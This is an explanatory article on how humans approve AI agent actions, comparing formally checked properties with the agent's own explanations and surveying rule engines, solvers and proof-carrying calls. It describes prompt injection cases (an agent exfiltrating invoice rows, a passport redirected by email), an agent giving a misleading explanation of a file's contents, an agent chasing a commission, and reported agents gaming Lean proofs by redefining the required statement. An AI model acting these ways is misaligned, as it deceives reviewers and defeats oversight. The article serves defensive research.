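# Should humans approve AI actions from formal guarantees or from the model's explanation?

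## Two ways to present an AI action for approval

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, files, payments or a browser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so many products make the agent pause and ask a person first. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such approval prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. The rules for when to ask vary. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a design for agents that work alongside people, the agent needs approval before it submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase, but not before it runs an ordinary web search. The approval screen can show properties of the action that a computer has checked,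 or the model's own account of what it is doing and why.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that distinguishes the two. A user asks an agent to check a batch of supplier invoices and email the results to an outside auditor, but restricts the email to "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection) and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and allowed the agent to send email, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows that the user's restriction rules out.

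Suppose the reviewer, the person who must answer, gets a screen of checked properties:

> Send email to: external auditor. Attachment: report.csv.
> Recipient is on the approved list: holds.
> Attachment contains nothing copied from individual invoice rows: does not hold.

Or suppose the screen carries the agent's reasons:

> I have reconciled the supplier invoices and put the results in report.csv. Your auditor needs them to finish the review and is on your approved list, so the file is ready to send.

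Almost anyone would refuse the action on the first screen, but only because of its last line, which someone had to think of beforehand. Without that line, the reviewer would see the same forbidden transfer with only a reassuring property beside it. The second screen reads well and doesn't require anyone to anticipate the problem, but it leaves out the fact the reviewer most needs.

### What goes into each screen

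The proposed action is the exact tool call the agent wants permission to run, including arguments such as the recipient and file. Both screens present this action, but each adds different information.

The first screen starts from a specification, which states precisely, in a language a computer can process, what must or must not happen. To express the English instruction "Summary totals only", a specification would have to define which data count as raw, which operations turn them into totals, and which files and recipients the rule covers. A program called a checker then compares the proposed action with the specification. A positive result is a formal guarantee that the action satisfies the specification, given stated assumptions. The guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research systems that let users set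 permissions for agents. Eleven ground their specifications in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, but none of the 21 comes with a proof that the program enforcing the rules is correct.

A checker must also not rely on the agent's word. Hossain and colleagues use a recorder that logs the calls the agent actually issues, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar choice by Anthropic's engineers, whose reviewer is a language model and therefore gives no formal guarantee. They remove the agent's prose before the reviewer sees an action, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

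The second screen shows an explanation, which is a model's ordinary-language account of what it is doing or why it is right. A faithful explanation correctly describes the action and the reasons that produced it. The agent's message about report.csv does neither. It calls the file "the results" without mentioning the rows, and it cites the auditor's needs as the reason, although a planted note changed the contents. The wording doesn't reveal these errors, because an explanation of an honest report would look the same.

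### Three things a reviewer may have to judge

The reviewer may need to know what the action is, whether it obeys a rule the user stated, and whether it is what the user wants. These questions are easy to confuse, but an action can pass on any one and fail on another.

It is often hard to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports about agents and file systems, and 31 of them involve approval prompts that gave the user too little information. Such prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine software installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The request to send report.csv has the same problem, because the user can tell little about a file's contents from its name.

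A checker is well suited to deciding whether an action obeys a stated rule, at least when the rule is simple. Wang and colleagues use the example of a rule that allows reading files only inside a project folder. A program can test every file access against it instantly and unambiguously. "Summary totals only" is harder to check because the email itself doesn't show the violation, so the checker has to trace report.csv back through earlier steps to the rows it came from. If part of that history is missing, the correct result is "unknown", which Hossain and colleagues keep separate from both "allowed" and "violation".

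An action can follow every rule the user wrote down and still not be what the user wanted. Anthropic's engineers describe a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, which no rule forbade, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This can happen even when a rule is written carefully. If a supplier sent only one invoice, its "total" is the amount of that invoice, so a file of totals discloses the kind of figure the user hoped to keep private. Such a difference between the specification and what the person wanted is a specification mismatch, and a formal guarantee does not cover it. An explanation can reveal the mismatch ("I took 'old branches' to include the shared ones"), provided the explanation is accurate and the reviewer notices the problem.

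So neither screen covers everything, and arguing from first principles does little to settle which is better. To find out, we have to look at how reviewers use them.

### How to score an approval screen

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory is a branch of psychology that studies how people tell two kinds of event apart when the evidence is uncertain. When applied to approvals, the theory starts from four possible outcomes.

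| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | Correct approval (a "hit") | Wrongful refusal (a "miss") |
| Bad action | Unsafe approval (a "false alarm") | Correct refusal (a "correct rejection") |

The names in quotation marks come from the theory. They can be confusing here because a "false alarm" in this table means that a bad action went through without an alarm.

Two percentages summarise the table. The legitimate approval rate is the share of good proposed actions that reviewers approve, and the unsafe approval rate is the share of bad ones they approve. Unsafe approvals are a form of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because a screen can lower the unsafe approval rate by making reviewers reject everything.

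A single number, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the rates into a measure of discrimination, or how well a reviewer tells good actions from bad:

d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

Take a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The function z turns a percentage into the point on that curve with that percentage of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who approves 84% of good actions and 16% of bad ones has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who approves both at the same rate has a d′ of 0 and is not telling them apart.

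The formula comes from a model in which each proposed action gives the reviewer some impression of how acceptable it is, and the reviewer approves if that impression clears a personal threshold. Good actions make a better impression on average, but some good ones look odd and some bad ones look fine. If the impressions of good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both approval rates but not d′.

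The position of the threshold reflects the reviewer's general leaning towards approving or refusing. It is usually measured as c = −½ × [z(legitimate approval rate) + z(unsafe approval rate)], which is negative for reviewers who lean towards approving and positive for those who lean towards refusing. A leaning is not necessarily a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that, for people who work with automated classifiers, the best threshold depends on how good or bad each possible outcome is.

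An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Three groups of reviewers each judge 100 good and 100 bad actions. On every request, the first group sees a plain prompt, the second sees the prompt with an amber warning, and the third sees a large red warning.

| Screen | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90 | 40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Amber warning | 50 | 6 | 1.55 | +0.78 |
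| Red warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.58 |

Reviewers who saw the red warning refused every action, which prevented all unsafe approvals but also kept the agent from doing any work. The formula for d′ breaks down at exactly 0%, where z is infinite. A common fix, which *Mistaking imagination for reality* applies to extreme scores in a perception experiment, is to add half a count, here half an approval in each column. The d′ of 0 in this row means that the reviewers' answers give no evidence that they could tell good actions from bad, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't. The amber warning is more likely to mislead a researcher because it looks like a success. Unsafe approvals fell from 40% to 6%, but only because reviewers had become warier of every action, not because they had become better at telling good ones from bad.

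A test with too few true items can make general scepticism look like better discrimination. This happened with the Bad News Game, an online game meant to teach people to spot false posts on social media. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol and colleagues, 2020) judged the game effective after finding that players believed false posts less afterwards, but its test had 18 false posts and only 3 true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 353 people and 8 true posts. Belief in false posts again fell, by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true posts fell by 0.51. Players had become more sceptical but no better at telling true posts from false ones. A later study with Indian news headlines, *Re-examining the bad news game*, also found no improvement in discrimination. A test of approval screens that includes only bad actions,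 or very few good ones, would be open to the same error.

In practice, people seem to lean the other way and approve most agent actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a separate experiment, researchers swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 86.4% of 1,053 paid testers approved it. If we treat the 97% as the approval rate for legitimate actions, the two figures imply a d′ of roughly 0.8 and a c of about −1.5. The calculation is crude because the figures come from different people doing different work, and Anthropic published them to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, it suggests that people are poor at telling dangerous actions from legitimate ones and strongly inclined to approve both. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's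 output and neglect evidence against it, may be part of the reason.

### Why trust is a poor measure, and why refusals are costly

Asking reviewers how much they trust the agent, or how confident they feel, doesn't show how well they tell good actions from bad ones, though it would be much easier than testing them. Trust mainly changes how readily reviewers approve actions, so a reviewer who trusts the agent more will probably approve more good actions and more bad ones. Confidence can even rise for the wrong reason. Hossain and colleagues cite an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raised their false confidence.

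Users' willingness to let actions run without review also doesn't show whether those actions deserved approval. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users let the coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as steadily growing trust, which is plausible.

People sometimes trust a safeguard that is partly absent, and a survey of satisfied users would not detect this problem. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot with a permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally of an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

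Counting decisions is better, but the counts must be interpreted carefully when bad actions are rare, as they appear to be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that approves around 99% of the actions that reach it. This is only indirect evidence, since the reviewer makes mistakes, but 1% can serve as a working figure for the share of bad actions. Of 1,000 requests, 10 would then be bad and 990 good. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is nearly useless as a score.

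With the invented screens, reviewers of those 1,000 requests would wrongly refuse 99 good actions and let 4 bad ones through under the plain prompt. Under the amber warning, they would wrongly refuse 495 and let through 0.6 on average. The warning stops 3.4 more bad actions but adds 396 wrongful refusals, or about 116 for each extra bad action stopped. In the original test, where half the actions were bad, it added 40 wrongful refusals and stopped 34 more bad actions, a ratio of a little over one to one. The reviewers behaved identically in both settings, and only the mix of good and bad actions changed. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their own test had an even split that real use will not have.

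Whether 116 to 1 is acceptable depends on the stakes and on what happens after a refusal. The ratio might be acceptable for keeping a customer database from leaking, but it would be absurd for preventing a misdirected calendar invitation. Anthropic's engineers tested their automated reviewer on 10,000 real actions by company staff and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They point out that even this rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every block ended the session. They therefore let the agent look for another route, so a wrongful block usually means only a single retry.

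## How a computer checks a proposed action

Checks range in strength from accurately showing the reviewer the tool call to requiring a mathematical proof about everything the call might do, with rule engines and solvers in between. Stronger checks can rule out more kinds of harm, but someone must first specify more about the tools and the world.

### Showing the exact call

A program outside the agent can intercept a tool call before it reaches the tool and display its arguments, such as the recipient, the amount or the file name. The program reads these from the call itself, so the agent's prose can't alter what it displays. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that also tests each call against a policy. The host program, which runs the agent, treats the call as untrusted data and looks up the relevant facts in its own records. If someone plants a note saying that a customer has already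 approved something, the note doesn't affect the check, because the host looks for the approval in those records and not in the agent's message.

The reviewer has to trust the code that displays the proposed call, and trust that the call displayed is the one that runs. An agent could ask to send report.csv, wait for approval, and then replace the file's contents before sending it. *LEANGUARD* ties a user's confirmation to the exact proposal and to a particular revision of the underlying records, so the confirmation doesn't carry over if either changes. Each confirmation can be used only once.

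### Rules that permit or block a call

An accurate display leaves the whole decision to the reader, whereas a rule engine makes part of it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built an engine called FORGE, whose rules use Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains planted instructions, and the agent reads a sensitive internal file and tries to send an email to an outsider. One rule stops it:

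`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The rule denies an action if it sends something outside, untrusted material influenced it, and it carries sensitive data.

FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and notes which earlier events could have influenced each later one. The engine then applies the rules to these facts until it can derive nothing new. Here it marks the vendor's document as tainted and the internal file as secret. The email depends on both, so it inherits both labels, and the engine derives "Deny". This process always stops and gives one answer if the set of facts is finite. FORGE blocks the action if the engine derives "Deny", permits it if the engine derives only "Allow", and otherwise uses the operator's chosen default.

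The guarantee holds if every relevant action passes through FORGE, the recorded facts are accurate, and the policy is right. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so if FORGE failed to record that a document came from outside, the email would look untainted and could go through. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem with a separate verdict of "unknown". Palumbo and colleagues reduce the risk by recording an influence wherever there might have been one, which makes errors more likely to block actions.

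That caution can also block legitimate actions. Applied unchanged to the supplier invoices, the rule would block both the forbidden file of raw rows and a legitimate file of totals, since the totals depend on the same rows and the agent has read the same planted note. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. In simulated airline customer service, however, where the rules encoded the company's own policy, task success rose with enforcement from 74.7% to 81.5%. The median check there took less than a millisecond.

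### Testing a call with a solver

Some safety conditions are easier to express as arithmetic than as rules about events. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use a solver called Z3, which takes a set of logical and arithmetic statements and looks for values that make all of them true. Their system gives it one combined formula:

C = s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ

Here, s is the current state, ⟦j⟧ is the proposed call translated into logic, Φ is the list of safety conditions, and ∧ means "and". The system runs the call if Z3 finds values that satisfy the formula and blocks it if Z3 shows that no such values exist.

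Suppose an agent may transfer at most €1,000 a day, has already sent €700, and asks to send €400. The solver receives sent = 700, amount = 400 and sent + amount ≤ 1,000. These cannot all be true, so the transfer doesn't run. Wu and colleagues tried an attack that splits a large transfer into small ones. That attack fails for the same reason, provided the state includes the running total.

"Satisfiable" means that at least one possible outcome respects the conditions, so it shows that an action is safe only if the action has just one possible outcome. Suppose the agent asks to send €290 and the bank adds an unspecified fee. The formula is satisfiable because the solver can set the fee to zero, but a real fee of €15 would take the total to €1,005, over the limit. It would be safer to have the solver search for a fee that breaks the limit and block the call if it finds one. Wu and colleagues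 avoid this problem by assuming that each action has a single known result and that real execution has no effects missing from their model. They also assume that the agent cannot change the safety conditions or act without going through the solver.

In the scenarios they tested, their prototype stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. Solving took 0.44 milliseconds on average. They describe these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not representative benchmarks.

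### Requiring a proof with every call

A different approach, proof-carrying code, makes the party that wants to act do the hard reasoning. George Necula introduced it in 1997. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and the stranger supplying the program includes a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the stranger or work out why the program is safe.

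*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to individual tool calls. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa, but cannot inspect the agent. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the family's passport and a €300 fee for the agency. The agent can affect the outside world only by sending the Airlock a tool call with a proof attached.

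The contract has three main clauses. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. The passport may go only to the designated consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both sides fixed when they signed. If x stands for the records of the task, the condition is:

B(x) ⟺ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(h, n, m) ∈ x.booked: x.rating(h) ≥ 7

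The middle part means that no one other than the consulate has received the passport. The last part means that every booking, consisting of a hotel h, a night n and an amount m, is at a hotel with a recorded rating of at least 7.

This condition describes acceptable records and doesn't mention tool calls. To get from one to the other, the Airlock uses a model of each tool, D(i, s, s′), which is true if a call with input i, starting from state s, could pass through or end in state s′. It then forms the statement that the agent has to prove. In simplified form, with C for the contract's full condition, which also includes a 30-day deadline:

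For every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C:
(∃s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′))

The part with ∀ ("for every") requires every outcome the model allows, including those midway through the call, to satisfy the contract. A satisfiability test would require only one such outcome. The part with ∃ ("there is") requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no outcomes that could break a clause. The agent sees only part of the state (the passport's contents, for instance, stay hidden), so the opening line requires the proof to hold whatever the hidden part contains. The complete version also covers changes that might happen while the Airlock is checking the proof.

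The agent requests a rating for Hotel Aurora, and the Airlock records an 8. The agent then asks to book Aurora for the first night at €900. If the hotel refuses, there is no new booking that could break a clause. If it confirms, total commitments are at most €900, which is below €2,000, nobody has received the passport, and the only booked hotel has a rating of 8. The agent's proof covers both possible replies, the checker accepts it, and the booking request goes through.

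Before trying Aurora, the agent had asked to book Hotel Belvedere for €260, because Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The price was acceptable, but the hotel had no recorded rating. The statement to prove was therefore false in the case where the hotel confirmed, and a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. The booking did not run, and the agent received an error message. It then requested a rating and got a 5. It asked again, seeking a higher one, and got the same recorded 5.

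The Airlock has to write the statement to be proved, because an agent that supplied its own could prove something true but irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a subtler version of this problem, in which a definition submitted with the proof redefines the required statement as simply "True", so the proof is valid but shows nothing about the proposed action. They report that AI agents have exploited changes of notation this way in a system that accepted proofs in Lean, a language and program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Their own implementation also uses Lean, but they propose building the statement from fixed definitions that a submission cannot change.

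### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, finding a proof can take a long search through possible steps and intermediate results, but the checker only has to confirm that each step of the finished proof follows from fixed rules. People have to trust the checker, so it helps that it can be a small program. The agent can use any method to find the proof, including another AI model, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

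A checker that verifies proofs submitted by the agent doesn't need to be able to decide every question itself. No general procedure can do that in a sufficiently expressive logic, so a rule engine has to use simpler rules, which may be stricter than the goal requires. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a three-night booking with a €2,000 budget. A rule that caps each night at €600 keeps the total within budget, but it rejects a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total €1,900. An agent that submits proofs can book those nights by proving that the total is within budget.

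This example somewhat overstates the advantage of proofs, since a rule engine could simply keep a running total. An ordinary program could decide all three travel clauses. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that when a program can decide the exact condition, a rule engine can enforce it once someone has derived the right rule. The advantage of proofs is clearer when tools have many possible outcomes and the right rule is hard to work out in advance. They leave to future evaluation whether agents can find proofs in such cases quickly enough and with little enough compute. If an agent can't find a proof, the call doesn't run, even if it was safe, so a weak prover gets fewer legitimate calls approved.

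### Why the agent's motives do not matter to the result

The agent in the example misbehaves twice for different reasons. It tries to book Belvedere to earn a commission, and later it tries to send the passport to x@visa.io because an email told it to. The Airlock rejects the booking because there is no rating, and the passport transfer because the address isn't the consulate's. It does this without detecting the commission motive or the prompt injection.

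Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the clauses hold throughout the contract for any sequence of requests and any attempted proofs. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Each accepted call has a proof that it keeps them satisfied, and everything the Airlock does between calls keeps them satisfied too. This induction doesn't depend on what the agent wants, whereas the value of an agent's explanation depends on whether the model is honest and understands its own reasons. A proof doesn't have to describe those reasons, so the proof about Aurora doesn't help someone who wants to know why the agent chose it.

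The proof shows only that the result is within the contract's limits, so the agent's motives still affect its choices inside those limits. If two hotels are both rated 8, the agency's agent can choose the one that pays a commission, and it can spend the whole €2,000 when €1,200 would have bought a similar trip.

The theorem also rests on assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. The proof checker must be sound, and the Airlock must run as designed, which includes starting the contract in a compliant state and keeping it compliant between calls. The agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. The tool models must include everything the tools can do, and the records must describe the world correctly. The clauses must also provide the protection that the family and the agency want.

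### What has been built, proved or only proposed

Several other designs from 2026 attach some kind of certificate to an action, but these certificates differ greatly. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) uses "proof" to mean a record, not a logical argument. Each action gets a file of evidence that shows what the agent proposed, under whose authority, what the system assumed, who approved the action and what happened. The file can help an auditor afterwards, but it doesn't establish that every possible outcome of the action is acceptable.

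*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes certificates that are closer to Necula's idea. Lean checks the conditions that must hold before and after each step, and the steps link into a certificate for the whole sequence. In a test on a small file system, this approach blocked 67% of deliberately inserted unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's 95% target, and no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. Lean checked the conditions correctly, but a third of the unsafe actions passed, and these show which conditions someone still needs to add.

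Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes turning a policy into an algebraic expression that equals 0 if the policy holds and is positive if it doesn't. "The recipient r is the consulate c" becomes (r − c)², which is 0 only when the two match. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication, so a rule that also allows an embassy e becomes (r − c)² × (r − e)². A cryptographic proof can then show that the expression equals 0 without revealing all the data behind it. For example, a company could show that a payment obeyed its policy without disclosing its accounts.

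Two more projects use Lean to verify the checking machinery. *Agenra* (2026) is a language for authorising agents' actions, and some of its proofs cover the actual functions that do the checking. Michael and Roesner found no such proof in any of the systems they surveyed. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean for the logic of its contracts, but explicitly not for claims about how a deployed system behaves.

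| Design | Built or tested | Proved | Assumed or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Working rule engine, several benchmarks | Enforcement follows from the design | Complete interception, accurate facts, a correct policy |
| Wu and colleagues | Prototype, illustrative scenarios | Safety theorem, on paper | A faithful translation of calls into logic |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | Published implementation | Safety theorems, with proofs checked in Lean | Accurate tool models; practical use not yet evaluated |
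| Koomullil | Compiled certificates, small file-system test | Certificate logic, in Lean | A summary card for each response, specified but not compiled |
| *Agenra* | Checking tool | Parts of the checking code and some companion models, in Lean | Tool declarations, the compiler, hidden effects |
| *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* | Formal definitions in Lean | Core theorems, in Lean | The link from the theorems to a real system |
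| Wang | Reference implementation, 96 recorded runs | No logical proof about outcomes | Stronger protection of the records' integrity, such as cryptographic receipts |
| Gabbay | Not yet | The translation from logic to algebra, on paper | The compiler and the cryptographic system |

Rule engines have the most practical testing behind them and proof-carrying calls the strongest theorems. None of these projects has yet combined the two.

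### What no such check covers

A check covers only what its specification mentions. The travel contract requires a hotel for each of three nights, but nothing in its clauses or goal stops the agent from booking a different hotel every night. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They also point out that an agreement can satisfy both parties while harming someone else.

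A correct proof offers no protection if it relies on a wrong model of a tool. If the booking service adds a charge that its model leaves out, the records may show €1,950 when the family owes €2,050. Data can also leak outside the tools. An agent that runs on another company's servers sends that company whatever it reads, even if every tool call carries a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues that traced failures in formally verified distributed systems to specifications and to interactions with unverified components.

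Matters of judgement are harder still to check, because no formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. The travel contract instead has a fixed AI model assign a number. The checker can confirm that the recorded number is at least 7, but not that the hotel deserves it, and a hotel could write its description to get a high number from the model. Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that it is correct about the world. His certificates are meant to provide only computational verification.

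### What is left for a person to approve

If the computer blocks every action that breaks a rule, every action that reaches a reviewer follows that rule. A line such as "Recipient is on the approved list: holds" would then appear on every screen, so it couldn't help the reviewer tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose, as earlier, that 10 in 1,000 requested actions are bad, and that a check blocks two-thirds of the bad ones and none of the good ones, roughly as in Koomullil's test. About 993 requests would reach the reviewer, about 3 of them bad, and all 993 would carry the same line. Fewer bad actions would get through, but the reviewer's task would be no easier. Showing a checked property is more useful when the computer doesn't enforce it, or when the result is "unknown" and a person has to decide what to do.

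Sometimes a rule requires human approval. Palumbo and colleagues include a rule that denies a protected action unless an approval has been recorded. The reviewer's answer is then one of the facts the engine uses. The engine can guarantee that somebody said yes, but not that they had a good reason. It also matters whether a "no" would have stopped the action, so Wang labels each approval by whether the system could pause the action beforehand or only recorded it afterwards.

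With automatic enforcement, people also give some approvals earlier. In the travel example, the family does not approve individual bookings. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency its €300 without asking the family again. The family's main decision was to sign the contract, so its protection depends on whether it understood the clauses and whether they matched what it wanted.

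## When the checked property is not what the person meant

The checker in the travel example has access to the contract's clauses but not to the wishes they were meant to express. A valid proof can therefore certify a property that the person did not intend.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a program that sorts a list, where the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof that the program meets the specification is valid, but the specification left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

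### A rule that is too loose and one that is too strict

The restriction on the supplier invoices, "summary totals only", can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model translates it into this rule for every email e to the auditor:

∀f ∈ attachments(e): ¬HasInvoiceRow(f)

In words, the rule is that no attachment f contains an invoice row. The agent, misled by the planted note, pastes the raw rows into the body of the email and attaches nothing. Without attachments, no f can break the rule, so the checker correctly reports that the rule holds, and the auditor receives the rows.

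A rule can also block too much. Suppose the model writes one rule for every email the agent sends, whoever the recipient is. The right form is "if the recipient is the auditor, then the email contains totals only":

recipient(e) = auditor → TotalsOnly(e)

An email to anyone else satisfies this automatically. If the model writes "and" in place of the arrow, the rule becomes:

recipient(e) = auditor ∧ TotalsOnly(e)

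Every email must now go to the auditor. When the agent asks to email a supplier to say that a payment will arrive on Friday, the checker correctly reports a violation, and the system blocks a harmless message.

More generally, let W be the set of actions the user would accept and S the set the specification allows. The specification is too loose if S contains actions outside W, too strict if S leaves out actions in W, and it can be both. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a specification "sound" if everything it allows is intended and "complete" if it allows everything intended. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the two words the other way round. A computer can often compare two formulas, but it can't check whether S equals W, because only the user knows W.

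### From a wish to a formula

Few users can write such formulas, so a model usually has to translate their intent into one. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing approaches typically leave this translation to a model call that nobody validates. The meaning can change at several points during translation.

People don't put everything they mean into words. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, point out that people omit thresholds and conditions they would add at once if they saw the consequences. No translator can recover these from the text. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants often left things out when they described an arrangement of objects in ordinary language. Having people write the formula themselves doesn't solve the problem, since participants also made mistakes in a formal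 language whose statements had English translations.

A person's request may have two meanings. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], which drops both. A model has to choose, and either result looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the user had in mind.

A model can translate even an unambiguous sentence into the wrong formula. Ye and Yin gave a small model the request "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes." It produced F[0,300] blind_closed, where F means "at some point", so closing the blind for an instant would satisfy it. The correct formula starts with G, which means "throughout". Both formulas have valid syntax. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that models write valid syntax in this kind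 of logic more than 90% of the time, but valid syntax doesn't show that a formula has the right meaning.

A formula also depends on definitions and software outside it. For example, the code behind the name TotalsOnly might only look for the word "summary" in a file name. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found that a solver called Sundance ignored the commands that mark where some assumptions stop applying. Sundance then produced a proof about a different problem from the one in the input, and a verified checker accepted it.

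Finally, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes tool calls that a user's standing permissions allow but their current request does not. For example, a user who generally lets an agent send email may want only a summary of the inbox today. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a similar problem in organisations, where the written policy an agent receives differs from the policy the business needs.

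### An audit of specifications written by people

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) measured how often specifications are wrong in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications from the English and tried to prove them equivalent to the references. When an agent judged a proof impossible, it had to give arguments or counterexamples to show why.

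The audit found flaws in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues based that count on Claude's results, which they inspected by hand. They sent every finding to CLEVER's creators, who accepted them all. In 13 other problems, the reference was sound, but the English description allowed a different, equally defensible reading.

| Defect | Problems affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
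| Wrong meaning | 21 | The formula expresses a different operation or condition, such as the midrange in place of the median |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | No program can satisfy the specification on some inputs, or the condition becomes empty |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Lean groups the parts differently from what the writer intended |
| Missing requirement | 8 | The specification accepts wrong outputs |
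| "For every" covers impossible inputs | 7 | For example, it demands a list of negative length |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Nothing covers zero or an empty list, for example |
| Whole-number arithmetic | 4 | In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 |
| Reading past the end of a list | 4 | Lean supplies a default value, which weakens the condition |
| Mismatched number types | 3 | The specification becomes impossible to satisfy |
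| An alternative that is trivially true | 3 | Trivial programs pass |
| A "there exists" that is trivially true | 2 | The condition rules out nothing |
| Needless extra requirement | 2 | The specification rejects correct outputs |

The column adds up to 85 because five problems have two defects each. In 48 of the 80 flawed specifications, the writer made a mistake with a feature of Lean. The incorrect "and" in the rule about the auditor is an example of the most common mistake of this kind.

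Including one more problem, which had a faulty helper function, 81 entries had a flaw, and for 34 of them Claude wrote a program and proved it correct against the flawed text. By a rough classification, the flaw weakened the specification in 17 entries, and Claude produced a proof for 13 of these, compared with 21 of the other 64. Attempting a proof therefore exposes rules that are too strict better than rules that are too loose, and loose rules are more dangerous for an approval screen.

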